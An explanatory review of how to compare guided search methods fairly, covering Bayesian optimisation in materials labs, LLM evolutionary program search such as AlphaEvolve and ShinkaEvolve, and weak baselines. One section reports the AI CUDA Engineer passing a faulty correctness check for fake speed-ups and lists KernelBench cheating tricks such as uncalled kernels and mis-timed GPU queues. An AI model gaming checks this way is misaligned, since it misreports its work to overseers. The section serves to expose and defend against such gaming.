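The last problem may affect one of the human comparisons in the table. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials. Bayesian optimisation needed ten, but only with suitable settings, which a researcher with a new problem would have to choose before knowing the answer.

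Old data can also make guidance look less useful than it is. If an earlier guided search collected the data, most of the stored combinations may already be promising, so choosing randomly among them works much better than choosing randomly from the whole space.

Computer models have a different weakness. A fitted model is often smoother than the material it represents, and Bayesian optimisation does best on smooth problems, so a simulation can exaggerate its advantage. The largest factor in the table, 100, comes from a simulated search for ways of making thin metal films, using a model fitted to real measurements. The algorithm needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

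*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both simulations and a real search. In simulations based on measurements of a bismuth and titanium oxide, the system found the best conditions for making a given crystal phase two to five times faster than random sampling. In a real search on tin oxides, it learned an accurate map of the phases in fewer than ten experiments. An earlier study used 105, but it was exhaustive and did not try to save experiments. The real search is better evidence that the system works in a laboratory, but the simulations better show how much its guidance helps because they compare it with random sampling.

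### Repeated runs and intervals

Comparing one guided search with one random search is a poor measure of efficiency because the result depends heavily on luck. In the example with a target in the top 1%, random sampling typically takes 69 experiments, but about one random search in ten succeeds within 11 experiments and another one in ten is still unsuccessful after 229. Even if the guided search always took 12 experiments, a single comparison could easily give an acceleration factor anywhere between 0.9 and 19.

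Repeating the searches narrows this range. With 100 random searches, the estimated factor would fall between about 4 and 7.4 in 95% of cases. With 500, the number of trials that Chang and colleagues ran for most of their strategies, it would fall between about 5 and 6.5. Guided searches also vary, because their initial experiments and measurement errors differ, so a real study needs to repeat both kinds of search. Few laboratories can run hundreds of physical searches, but even three or four would show whether the first result was a fluke.

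*Post-ageing guided closed-loop discovery of multi-element alloy catalysts for automotive exhaust purification* compares a guided search with random exploration on three measures of catalyst performance. The guided search found improved catalysts in 27.0%, 44.3% and 37.2% of its experiments, against 1.3%, 3.1% and 1.5% for random exploration. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap on any measure, but an interval also has to measure the right kind of variation. The paper reports a gain of 20 to 30 times, but the ratios are about 21, 14 and 25.

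The gain is far too large to be chance under a statistical test that assumes each experiment is independent, but the experiments in a guided search are not. Once the search finds a good alloy, it tests similar ones, so a single lucky find can produce dozens of hits. Intervals calculated from individual experiments can therefore be too narrow. To measure how much the gain varies between searches, the researchers would have to repeat the whole search several times from different initial experiments.

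## Comparing program-search methods at equal cost

In program search, a language model writes the candidate programs. The search runs entirely on computers, so fair comparisons should be easier than in laboratories, which can seldom afford to repeat a whole search. Developers often compare methods by the number of programs tested, although one method may use several times as many tokens per program as another. Several studies in 2026 instead gave each method the same amount of money or tokens, and simple methods often did as well as elaborate ones.

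### How evolutionary program search works

Evolutionary program search changes programs again and again and builds on the versions that score well. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It has four parts:

1. An archive holds the programs found so far, with their scores.
2. A language model receives one of these programs, the parent, along with a few others as inspiration, and proposes changes to the parent's code.
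3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. A rule determines which programs stay in the archive and which become parents.

One of the standard test problems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, then adds up the radii. A person can reach 2.541 by hand with a five-by-five grid of circles of radius 0.1 and a small circle in the gap between four of them. The best published packing before AlphaEvolve totaled 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358.

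For packing problems, AlphaEvolve's archive stores programs that search for packings rather than the packings themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best packing found so far. Programs that greatly improve a poor packing tend to score best early in the search, and programs that fine-tune a good packing tend to score best later.

AlphaEvolve combines two methods for choosing which programs to keep, because an archive of only the highest-scoring programs might soon contain only variants of one idea. One method divides the programs into groups called islands, which evolve mostly on their own. The other sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), when the archive is full, the system ranks the programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some.

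Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of programs for a typical search. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, presented an open-source system from Sakana AI that beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after testing only 150. One of its innovations is the way it chooses parents. Each program in the archive gets a weight:

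weight = σ(λ(F − median)) / (1 + N)

F is the program's score, the median is the median score of the programs on its island, and N is the number of new programs already derived from it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a program at the median, and λ sets how much the score matters. Suppose σ is 0.9 for the best program, which has already been a parent five times. Its weight is 0.9/(1 + 5), or 0.15. A median program that has never been a parent has a weight of 0.5, so the system picks it more than three times as often.

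ShinkaEvolve also filters out near-copies before testing them. It converts each new program's code into a list of numbers and compares that list with those of the other programs on the island. If the similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. The system learns which of several language models tends to produce the largest improvements and uses that one more often.

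### Two simple baselines at 20 dollars

In February 2026, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods:

- Random sampling sends the same prompt to the language model many times and keeps the best program. Other studies call this best-of-N or independent sampling. Unlike random sampling in a laboratory, it draws on everything the model knows, so even the first candidate may be good.
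- Sequential sampling writes 20 programs, then another 20 with three of the earlier ones in each prompt, along with their results. It picks those three at random from the programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

Each method had 20 dollars for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same instructions, with few hints. ShinkaEvolve tested 500 to 800 programs per problem for this money. Random sampling matched or beat it on four problems and sequential sampling on six. Separating the ties gives:

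| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

ShinkaEvolve did better than random sampling on five of the seven problems where their results differed. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and lost on three, which is too small a difference to show that it is the better method. But ShinkaEvolve's developers should show that its extra complexity improves results, because it has tens of settings, while sequential sampling has three and fits in a single file of code. Sequential sampling also took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because it can write and test many programs at the same time.

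The study's other tests gave similar results. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, on six. Random sampling beat AIDE on only two, even though Gideoni and colleagues let both baselines debug programs that crashed. Random sampling is therefore a weak method for some kinds of problem.

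### Hints and restated problems

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert advice: the best known result (given as 2.635), a suggestion to place circles at the corners and edges, and the name of a software routine for optimising the radii. ShinkaEvolve found its published packing in all three runs with this advice and in one of three runs without it. With only six runs, the evidence is weak. If the advice made no difference, four successes in six would still split this way one time in five. But the result is a reason to be careful with the figure of 150 programs, since part of that efficiency may come from the advice.

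Giving every method the same hints may not be fair either. When the two baselines received ShinkaEvolve's prompt, their best packings worsened, from 2.632 to 2.626 for random sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the advice addresses mistakes ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. Random sampling did benefit from an exact routine for computing the largest possible radii, with which it matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing after 1,000 samples.

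Reformulating a problem can matter even more. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values, with lower results being better. Earlier mathematicians had built the function as a weighted sum of up to four fixed curves and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept this formulation and reached 0.3521, as did all three methods in the new study. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed up to eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, again for 20 dollars. The new formulation lowered the result by 0.0039, about 20 times the improvement from AlphaEvolve's search.

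This works because any function made from four of the curves can also be made from eight by setting the other amounts to zero, so the best result in the larger search space is at least as good. Restricting the search space can likewise make the results worse. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the search builds a function out of steps. When the researchers allowed only ten steps, all three methods got stuck at 0.3824, compared with about 0.381 when the number was unlimited.

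Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space matters far more than the search method. This is convincing for problems where every method reaches the same limit, but that doesn't happen on all nine. The kissing number problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, in this case in 11 dimensions. ShinkaEvolve found an arrangement of 402 spheres and the two baselines each found one of 438, while AlphaEvolve had found one of 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert help, so its result is weak evidence about its search method, but the other three searches had clearly not reached the limit of the search space.

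### Choosing by a noisy score

Many programs, unlike circle packings, can score differently each time they are tested. Gideoni and colleagues also studied the design of scaffolds, programs that decide how to question a language model and combine its answers. The scaffolds had to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions in each set. To keep costs down, the searches tested each scaffold on the 2024 questions only three times, for 90 answers in all.

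A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a percentage point takes about 60 repeats of each question, so with three repeats it would be about 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about five points better than it is, because picking the top score after testing favors scaffolds that got lucky.

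The scaffolds that the searches chose did much worse on the 2025 questions than on those used to select them. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, but by only about 5% for a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain why accuracy fell for all the methods, but not why it fell more for the searches. The majority vote, which requires no search, also had the highest accuracy on the 2025 questions. When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from random sampling.

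The recommended procedure is to give every scaffold a short first test and the top 20% a longer one. With this procedure, random sampling found a scaffold about as accurate as a majority vote of ten answers. Better measurement improved the result, with no change in how the method proposed scaffolds.

### Counting every token

A budget in dollars depends on current prices, and counting programs ignores how much model use each one requires. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (November 2026), Xu, Han and colleagues counted tokens instead. They included every model call in a single total, even calls that wrote notes, checked for novelty or produced no usable program. Each search could use up to 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

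This makes it possible to calculate the token price of a tested program:

token price = tokens spent so far / programs tested so far

Comparing methods by tokens instead of attempts can reverse a claim of efficiency. Suppose an evolutionary search finds a good program after 150 attempts at 25,000 tokens each, and random sampling finds one after 600 attempts at 5,000 tokens each. Measured in attempts, the evolutionary search has an acceleration factor of 4. But it used 3.75 million tokens and random sampling used 3 million, so its acceleration factor in tokens is 0.8, which makes it less efficient than random sampling.

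Xu and colleagues used 40 problems from past programming contests, such as planning a patrol route for a camera car. The search uses results from five public test cases, and hidden cases determine the final score. They adapted ShinkaEvolve to start from the problem statement and count all its calls toward the total. They also tested several forms of refinement, in which the model revises a program after receiving its results. Independent refinement starts over every six turns. FlashEvolve, their own method, starts most later attempts from the best program so far and switches to a different algorithm when that program stops improving.

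| Search | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,000 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 15,000 | 1542 |
| Sequential refinement | 36 | 17,000 | 1458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 13,000 | 1429 |
| Random sampling | 96 | 6,000 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | 27 | 22,000 | 1402 |

Independent refinement finished 158 points above ShinkaEvolve and 133 above random sampling, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. In a separate test, OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, finished about 200 points below both independent refinement and FlashEvolve. Xu and colleagues report that the extra rules in FlashEvolve brought no measurable gain over independent refinement.

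### Why repeated refinement did better

ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because its prompts were long. Programs included as inspiration filled 46% of a typical prompt, and a fifth of the calls meant to change a program produced nothing to test. A refinement prompt contains at most two programs, the best and the latest, with their results.

The number of tokens used per program only partly explains ShinkaEvolve's lower score. With 1.2 million tokens, ShinkaEvolve tested 47 programs, more than FlashEvolve tested with half as many tokens, but it scored 108 points lower. It therefore also gained less from each program.

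Random sampling has the opposite weakness, because it tested 96 programs per problem but never corrected any. A first attempt often has the right idea with a mistake in one place, which refinement can fix if the feedback shows what went wrong. When a program failed some of the public cases, independent refinement fully repaired it in the next turn 52% of the time, compared with 36% when the feedback gave only the number of valid cases and the total score. Final scores also fell with the reduced feedback, but not by enough to rule out chance.

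The benefit of refinement depends on the method. AIDE also revises programs but scored only three points above random sampling, while sequential refinement, which revises a single chain of programs without fresh starts, scored 32 points above it. A chain that starts with a poor algorithm may use its whole budget making small improvements to that algorithm. This hurt FlashEvolve badly on one problem, where it scored zero in nine of 18 runs. In each of those nine runs, its "best" program had passed no public cases, and later attempts kept building on it.

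The advantage over random sampling is also less certain than it appears in the table. Xu and colleagues had used ten of the 40 problems to develop FlashEvolve. It led random sampling by 260 points on those ten but by only 67 on the other 30, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. On ten newer contests, independent refinement scored slightly below random sampling. FlashEvolve still had a clear lead when the researchers combined all their benchmarks and left out the ten development problems, so the effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figures.

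Methods that use the same number of tokens can also differ in price, because model providers charge less for text that a model reads than for text that it writes, and archive methods have long prompts for the model to read. On ten of the problems, 600,000 tokens cost $6.11 with random sampling, $4.40 with FlashEvolve and $3.56 with a version of ShinkaEvolve. A comparison at equal dollars would therefore help ShinkaEvolve most. ShinkaEvolve would probably still trail FlashEvolve, since doubling its tokens was not enough to catch up, but it scored about the same as random sampling, which cost 72% more.

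### Evidence for evolution

In a September 2026 study of network control, evolution did better than plain prompting. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide a radio network's capacity among several services as their signals fade and recover. Plain prompting generated 64 separate programs and kept the best. Evolution generated 16, then repeatedly revised the four highest-scoring ones until it had also generated 64 in total. The researchers ran each method ten times.

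Evolution kept improving with more proposals, while prompting gained little after its first few programs. On unseen signal patterns, prompting achieved 16% of the possible improvement over a simple fixed rule, and evolution 32%. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The starting point mattered at least as much as the choice of method. A rule handwritten by the researchers achieved 59%, and evolution starting from that rule achieved 65%.

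Evolution and single prompting made the same number of proposals, but evolution used more tokens per proposal because its prompts contain a parent program. With equal token budgets, prompting would have had more attempts, although its flat curve suggests that they would not have helped much. In a simpler version of the task, evolution found a program that beat the best fixed division of capacity, while none of the 144 programs from single prompts did.

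Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared methods at equal token use in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They analysed 600 recorded runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, all with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample 4,000 to 6,000, so one proposal used about as many tokens as six samples. At equal tokens, and with programs that exploited faulty evaluators removed, evolution led independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, including one in which it was slightly behind. The other three combinations all involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution led by 23% to 28% on that problem.

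Oved and colleagues describe the advantage of evolutionary methods outside Heilbronn as small, but a percentage of the score is a poor measure of it. On circle packing, the three evolutionary methods beat random sampling by 1% to 4%. The best known packing is itself only 3.7% better than a simple grid with one extra circle, which a person can draw by hand. The strongest evolutionary method reached about 2.636, so a 4% lead puts random sampling at about 2.53, roughly the level of the grid. That method therefore achieved nearly all of the known improvement over the grid, while random sampling achieved none.

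Random sampling reached 2.632 on the same kind of problem in Gideoni and colleagues' test, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger model is more likely to write a good packing program on the first attempt, which probably explains much of the difference, though the prompts and budgets also varied.

Lange and colleagues compared different ways of choosing parent programs within their system, ShinkaEvolve. Always returning to the initial program without feedback did worst, and always changing the best program led to quick gains that soon stopped. With their weighted choice, the programs kept improving. This supports keeping more than one promising program, at least within ShinkaEvolve, but the comparison did not include a simpler system at equal cost.

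### Replies from the developers

ShinkaEvolve's developers took some part in criticizing it. Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs. Their involvement makes it less likely that the critics simply used the system badly.

The closest thing to a reply is a June 2026 competition entry, also titled *ShinkaEvolve*. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026) repeat that the system needs "orders-of-magnitude fewer evaluations than prior systems", and add that it made a team's program up to ten times faster in the 2025 ICFP programming contest, which the team won. This is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve is useful, but it doesn't show that spending the same money on sequential sampling would have achieved less. The number of evaluations also doesn't account for how much they cost.

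Gideoni and colleagues cite a later study by Tsoukalas and others on finding proofs of open mathematical statements. The study found that a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. At least three of its authors had also worked on AlphaEvolve, so they had no obvious reason to play down the system.

### Limits of the comparisons

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because one round of all three methods cost more than 70 dollars. Another set of runs could easily have changed some of the nine results. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows that single runs can mislead. On a task about sending data between cloud networks, the evolutionary method EvoX ranked last of three when each method was run once, but first when each was judged by its best of 40 runs. On circle packing, OpenEvolve averaged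 2.547 for a single run and 2.623 for the best of 40. A single 20-dollar run may therefore not be the best use of ShinkaEvolve's budget. Sequential sampling, by contrast, already restarts by design.

Xu and colleagues ran each search at least three times, but they had to modify the competing methods. ShinkaEvolve normally chooses among several language models, one of its main innovations, but here it had only one. It also normally starts from a working program. Here it had to write that program itself, which on one problem took 279,000 tokens, nearly half the budget.

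The budget was small for an archive method. ShinkaEvolve's archive had room for 40 programs, but the search tested only 27 on average, so on a typical problem the archive never filled up and the system hardly used its rule for which programs to keep. The comparison is a fair test of what the search can do with four dollars, but it doesn't test evolutionary search with thousands of programs, which is how Google used AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve was still improving when the money ran out, and it gained 54 points when its budget doubled.

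It is unclear how much larger budgets would change these results. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) found that most progress in evolutionary searches comes early, which suggests that a small budget is enough to get much of the benefit. But a new mathematical record may depend on the last tiny gain. Oved and colleagues note that in their token comparison, random sampling had levelled off while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution.

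### When the results can be reconciled

The studies held different things equal, and their results conflict less than their titles suggest:

| Study | Equal budget | Runs per evolutionary method | Result for evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gideoni and colleagues | 20 dollars | 1 | About level with sequential sampling |
| Xu and colleagues | 600,000 tokens | 3 | Behind independent refinement, level with random sampling |
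| Oved and colleagues | Tokens | 40 | Well ahead of random sampling on Heilbronn |
| Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari | 64 proposals | 10 | Ahead of random sampling |

They are compatible if showing a model its earlier programs and their results is often worth the tokens, while a large archive and elaborate selection rules are seldom worth them on a small budget. The network study's evolutionary method fits this explanation well. Each prompt included one parent program, its score and a summary of what went wrong, which makes the method closer to Xu and colleagues' refinement than to ShinkaEvolve.

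Results on the Heilbronn problem support the same conclusion. In Gideoni and colleagues' test, random sampling reached 0.0334, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.0356, and sequential sampling reached 0.0365, matching AlphaEvolve. Building on earlier programs clearly helped, as Oved and colleagues also found, but sequential sampling built on them without choosing programs by their scores.

Revision should help most when a decent program can improve in many small steps, or when first attempts usually fail in ways that feedback can explain. If a fresh attempt is usually close to the best possible result, making more attempts is more efficient. On one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, scheduling work for language model servers, all three evolutionary methods finished within 1% of random sampling. Better language models make better first attempts, so fresh attempts will probably be enough for more problems as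 models improve. None of these studies establishes whether a large archive is worthwhile over thousands of programs.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The disagreements come mostly from differences that researchers could have removed or reported. A fair comparison would follow these rules:

1. Give every method the same language model, problem statement, evaluator and starting program. If a prompt contains hints, test each method with and without them, since advice that helps one may harm another. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reran ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve with matched settings and budgets, but took AlphaEvolve's results from its published paper, so only the first two comparisons are of search methods alone.

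2. Charge for everything, including failed calls, notes and the work of writing the first program. Report the tokens read and written separately, so that readers can work out the cost at current prices.

3. Count the evaluator's time too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Terence Tao wrote with three colleagues, notes that AlphaEvolve's total evaluation time grows in proportion to the number of model calls. If each test took 1,000 seconds, the 96 programs from random sampling would need almost 27 hours of computing, compared with 7.5 hours for ShinkaEvolve's 27.

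4. Include both random sampling and a simple form of refinement as baselines. Beating random sampling alone may show only that feedback helps.

5. Tune all methods with equal effort, and let each divide its budget between long runs and fresh starts in the way that suits it. Choose these settings on other problems.

6. Report the best score at every budget, not just the last one. *FrugalEvo* (2026) uses the area under this curve as its measure of efficiency, which rewards early progress. The full curve is more useful to someone with a particular budget in mind.

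7. Test the chosen program again on new cases if its score is noisy, and state gains relative to both an easy solution and the best known one.

8. Repeat the whole search several times. At 70 dollars per problem, ten rounds of Gideoni and colleagues' nine-problem comparison would cost about 6,300 dollars. That is a lot for a student, but not for Google, which now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, one of its engineers.

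## Why reported speed-ups fail to hold up

Even a comparison that gives each method equal resources can mislead if the test is faulty, the baseline method is slow or the test problems are easy. A method that is faster on small problems can be slower on large ones, and an algorithm proven to need fewer operations doesn't necessarily take less time.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Neural networks run the same few kernels over and over, so a faster one can save a lot of computing.

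According to Clark in *Import AI 401*, the system used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, into CUDA, Nvidia's programming language. An evolutionary search then rewrote the code to make it faster, and a last stage combined parts of the best kernels. Sakana AI reported that the system could translate more than 90% of operations and make about 75% of them faster than PyTorch's own version, with speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times.

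Outsiders soon tested the published kernels. One with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was three times slower than the original. The fault was in the correctness test, which ran the PyTorch version to get the right answer, then ran the new kernel and compared the two outputs. The new kernel's output went to the same place in GPU memory where the right answer was still stored. If a kernel left its work undone, the test read the old answer and passed the kernel.

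Sakana AI published a correction, which Hackster added to its article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company acknowledged that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and had found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper.

Sakana AI's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), presents a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. It also gives examples of kernels that pass the checks of an existing benchmark, KernelBench, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, so Sakana AI did not create all of the loopholes. Still, a 150-fold gain over a library that engineers have tuned for years is surprising enough that the company should have checked it by hand before announcing it.

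### The hardware's limit

KernelBench's developers have since strengthened it. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, lists the common ways of cheating. Apart from the memory trick, a model may write a CUDA kernel and never call it, or skip CUDA and call an existing library. It may also run the calculation in one GPU queue while the timer measures another, so that the timer stops before the calculation is finished.

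One recommended safeguard is to calculate the shortest time the hardware could possibly need and reject any faster result. This works even if the tester doesn't know what trick produced the result. The calculation below is for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 processor.

1. Each of the 4,096² numbers in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. That makes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations.
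2. The H100 can do at most 990 trillion such operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
3. The processor also has to read two matrices and write one, about 96 megabytes in all. At 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.
4. It can do both at once, so the limit is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds.

The minimum run time of 0.138 milliseconds also limits the possible speed-up. If the existing library took 0.2 milliseconds, a new kernel could be at most 0.2/0.138, or 1.45, times faster. To be 150 times faster, it would have to finish in 0.0013 milliseconds, about a hundredth of the minimum.

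A correct kernel can beat such a limit by doing less work. Some of the original tasks averaged the output of a softmax, a function whose outputs always add to 1. The average is the same for every input, so a kernel can return that constant without calculating anything. The answer is right and the speed-up is real, but the speed-up is not evidence that the model can write fast kernels. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 tasks for this and similar flaws when it used the benchmark. The Stanford team then repaired or replaced many of them.

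The team also made many of the problems larger. Dozens had taken only microseconds, and at that scale starting a kernel can take longer than the calculation itself. If starting takes 0.01 milliseconds and calculating takes 0.003, a kernel that calculates twice as fast cuts the total from 0.013 to 0.0115 milliseconds, an apparent speed-up of only 1.13. In the new version, one such task takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013, so a kernel that calculates twice as fast would appear twice as fast.

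Stanford Scaling Intelligence warns that models find new loopholes as fast as people close old ones, and recommends reading the code of any high-scoring kernel. Hidden tests are another defence, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses them to measure cheating.

AI can still write fast kernels, and by May 2026 coding agents were winning prizes for them. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that their team won a first, a second and a third place in a contest with 245 submissions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 wrote every line of the team's kernels. A contest is better evidence than a company's own benchmark because the entrants do not choose their rivals.

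### A network against a greedy algorithm

In 2022, three researchers at Amazon published a neural network for problems such as maximum independent set, where the task is to choose as many nodes of a graph as possible without choosing two that are linked. They wrote that their method "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and could handle millions of variables.

For the independent set problem, they had compared it with only one algorithm, whose running time grew almost with the cube of the problem size and which they had timed on at most 500 nodes. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, tried a much simpler rival:

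1. Choose the node with the fewest remaining links.
2. Delete that node and its neighbours from the graph.
3. Repeat until no nodes are left.

On random graphs with five links per node, this greedy algorithm found sets about 6% larger than the neural network's. With a million nodes, it was also more than 10,000 times faster, and it ran on a laptop. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi regard it as the minimum that any new method has to beat, since other standard methods do better still. Simulated annealing, for example, is a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. On graphs with three links per node, it reaches 98.4% of a theoretical upper limit, and the best possible solution is probably at about 99.0% of that limit.

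In their reply to the comment, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) argued that greedy algorithms are expected to do well on sparse graphs, where each node has few links, and that the critics had picked an unrepresentative problem. They also changed the network's layers and one setting, which raised its result on graphs with three links per node to 94.7% of the upper limit, level with the greedy algorithm. A small gap remained on graphs with five links per node.

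Their answer on speed is weaker. Much of the original running time went to checking the finished set for linked nodes, and a simpler check removed most of that, so the figure of 10,000 is out of date. With the new check, they report that the network's time grows as n^0.8, where n is the number of nodes, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy algorithm. These exponents compare how the two times grow, not the times themselves. If the greedy algorithm were still 100 times faster at a million nodes and both trends continued, the network would catch up only at about 500 billion nodes. The n^0.8 trend cannot continue, because any method that reads the whole graph needs time at least proportional to n. It probably arises because smaller graphs do not keep the processor fully busy.

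On dense graphs, the two sides cite different problems. In a second reply, to a similar criticism by the physicist Stefan Boettcher, Schuetz and colleagues cite their own graph colouring results, in which the networks could outperform greedy algorithms. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi cite the search for a hidden group of fully connected nodes, where a different neural network did worse than standard methods. Both could be right, since a result on one problem is weak evidence about the other. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025), a later comparison of AI methods and classical algorithms on the independent set problem, did not end the doubts, as its title suggests.

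By 2026, many developers had turned to program search, using systems such as AlphaEvolve. A program found this way can start from the greedy algorithm and run on the same processor, which makes a fair comparison easier, but developers still have to choose a strong algorithm to compare it with.

### Fluid equations

Weak baselines were also common in research on fluids. Standard software simulates a flow by dividing space into a grid and solving equations for how the fluid at each point changes in small steps of time. This is slow, so researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard method at solving such equations. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline for the comparison.

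A baseline can be weak because it is more accurate than it needs to be. Suppose a network simulates a two-dimensional flow 100 times faster than standard software on a fine grid, but no more accurately than the same software on a grid four times coarser in each direction. The coarse grid has a sixteenth of the points, and the software can usually take time steps four times as long, so it runs about 64 times faster than on the fine grid. At equal accuracy, the network is about 1.6 times faster than the software (100/64).

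McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers tended to leave unfavourable results out of their papers, and that studies with unfavourable results were less likely to be published. The 79% covers only articles that claimed to beat their baseline, and some of those methods might have beaten a strong baseline too. Still, the share is high enough to justify doubting any such claim until someone has checked the baseline. Weak baselines are also harder to excuse in 2026, because an agent that can tune a new method overnight can also tune the baseline.

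### Hard and easy instances

Comparing a method with a fair rival shows little if the test problems are easy for every method. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argue that this is true of finding large independent sets in random graphs with few links per node, where standard algorithms come close to the best possible solution. Above about 16 links per node, the large independent sets separate into clusters, and a search that changes a few nodes at a time has trouble moving between them. When the number of links per node is very large, no known fast algorithm finds a set more than half as large as the best one. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi therefore propose tests on graphs with 20 and 100 links per node.

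Schuetz and colleagues doubt that graphs in which every node has the same number of links are useful, because real networks have a few hubs with very many links. This objection is fair if the aim is to predict how a method will do on a social network. But these harder graphs are better for finding out which of two methods is stronger, because most good methods finish within a percent or two of each other on the easy ones.

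A claim that an algorithm is faster should state whether it refers to the worst case or the typical case, because a gain in one need not carry over to the other. The worst case is the longest the algorithm takes on any instance of a given size, and the typical case is the time it takes on an ordinary instance. In 1965, the mathematician Jack Edmonds proposed that a good algorithm should have a guaranteed limit on its running time for every instance. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, recounts that Edmonds worried that this standard would exclude useful methods, including the simplex method for planning problems. Mathematicians later constructed instances on which standard versions of the simplex method take exponentially many steps, but it is fast on most problems that companies solve.

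Random logic puzzles show how much difficulty can vary among problems of the same size. In the best-known kind, each of n variables is either true or false. Each constraint concerns three variables and forbids one of their eight possible combinations, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With m constraints, the average number of solutions is:

2^n × (7/8)^m

With 100 variables, the average changes rapidly as constraints are added:

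| Constraints per variable | Average number of solutions | What a search usually meets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10^18 | Solutions almost everywhere |
| 4.27 | 220,000 | Long dead ends |
| 8 | 5 × 10^−17 | Contradictions early on |

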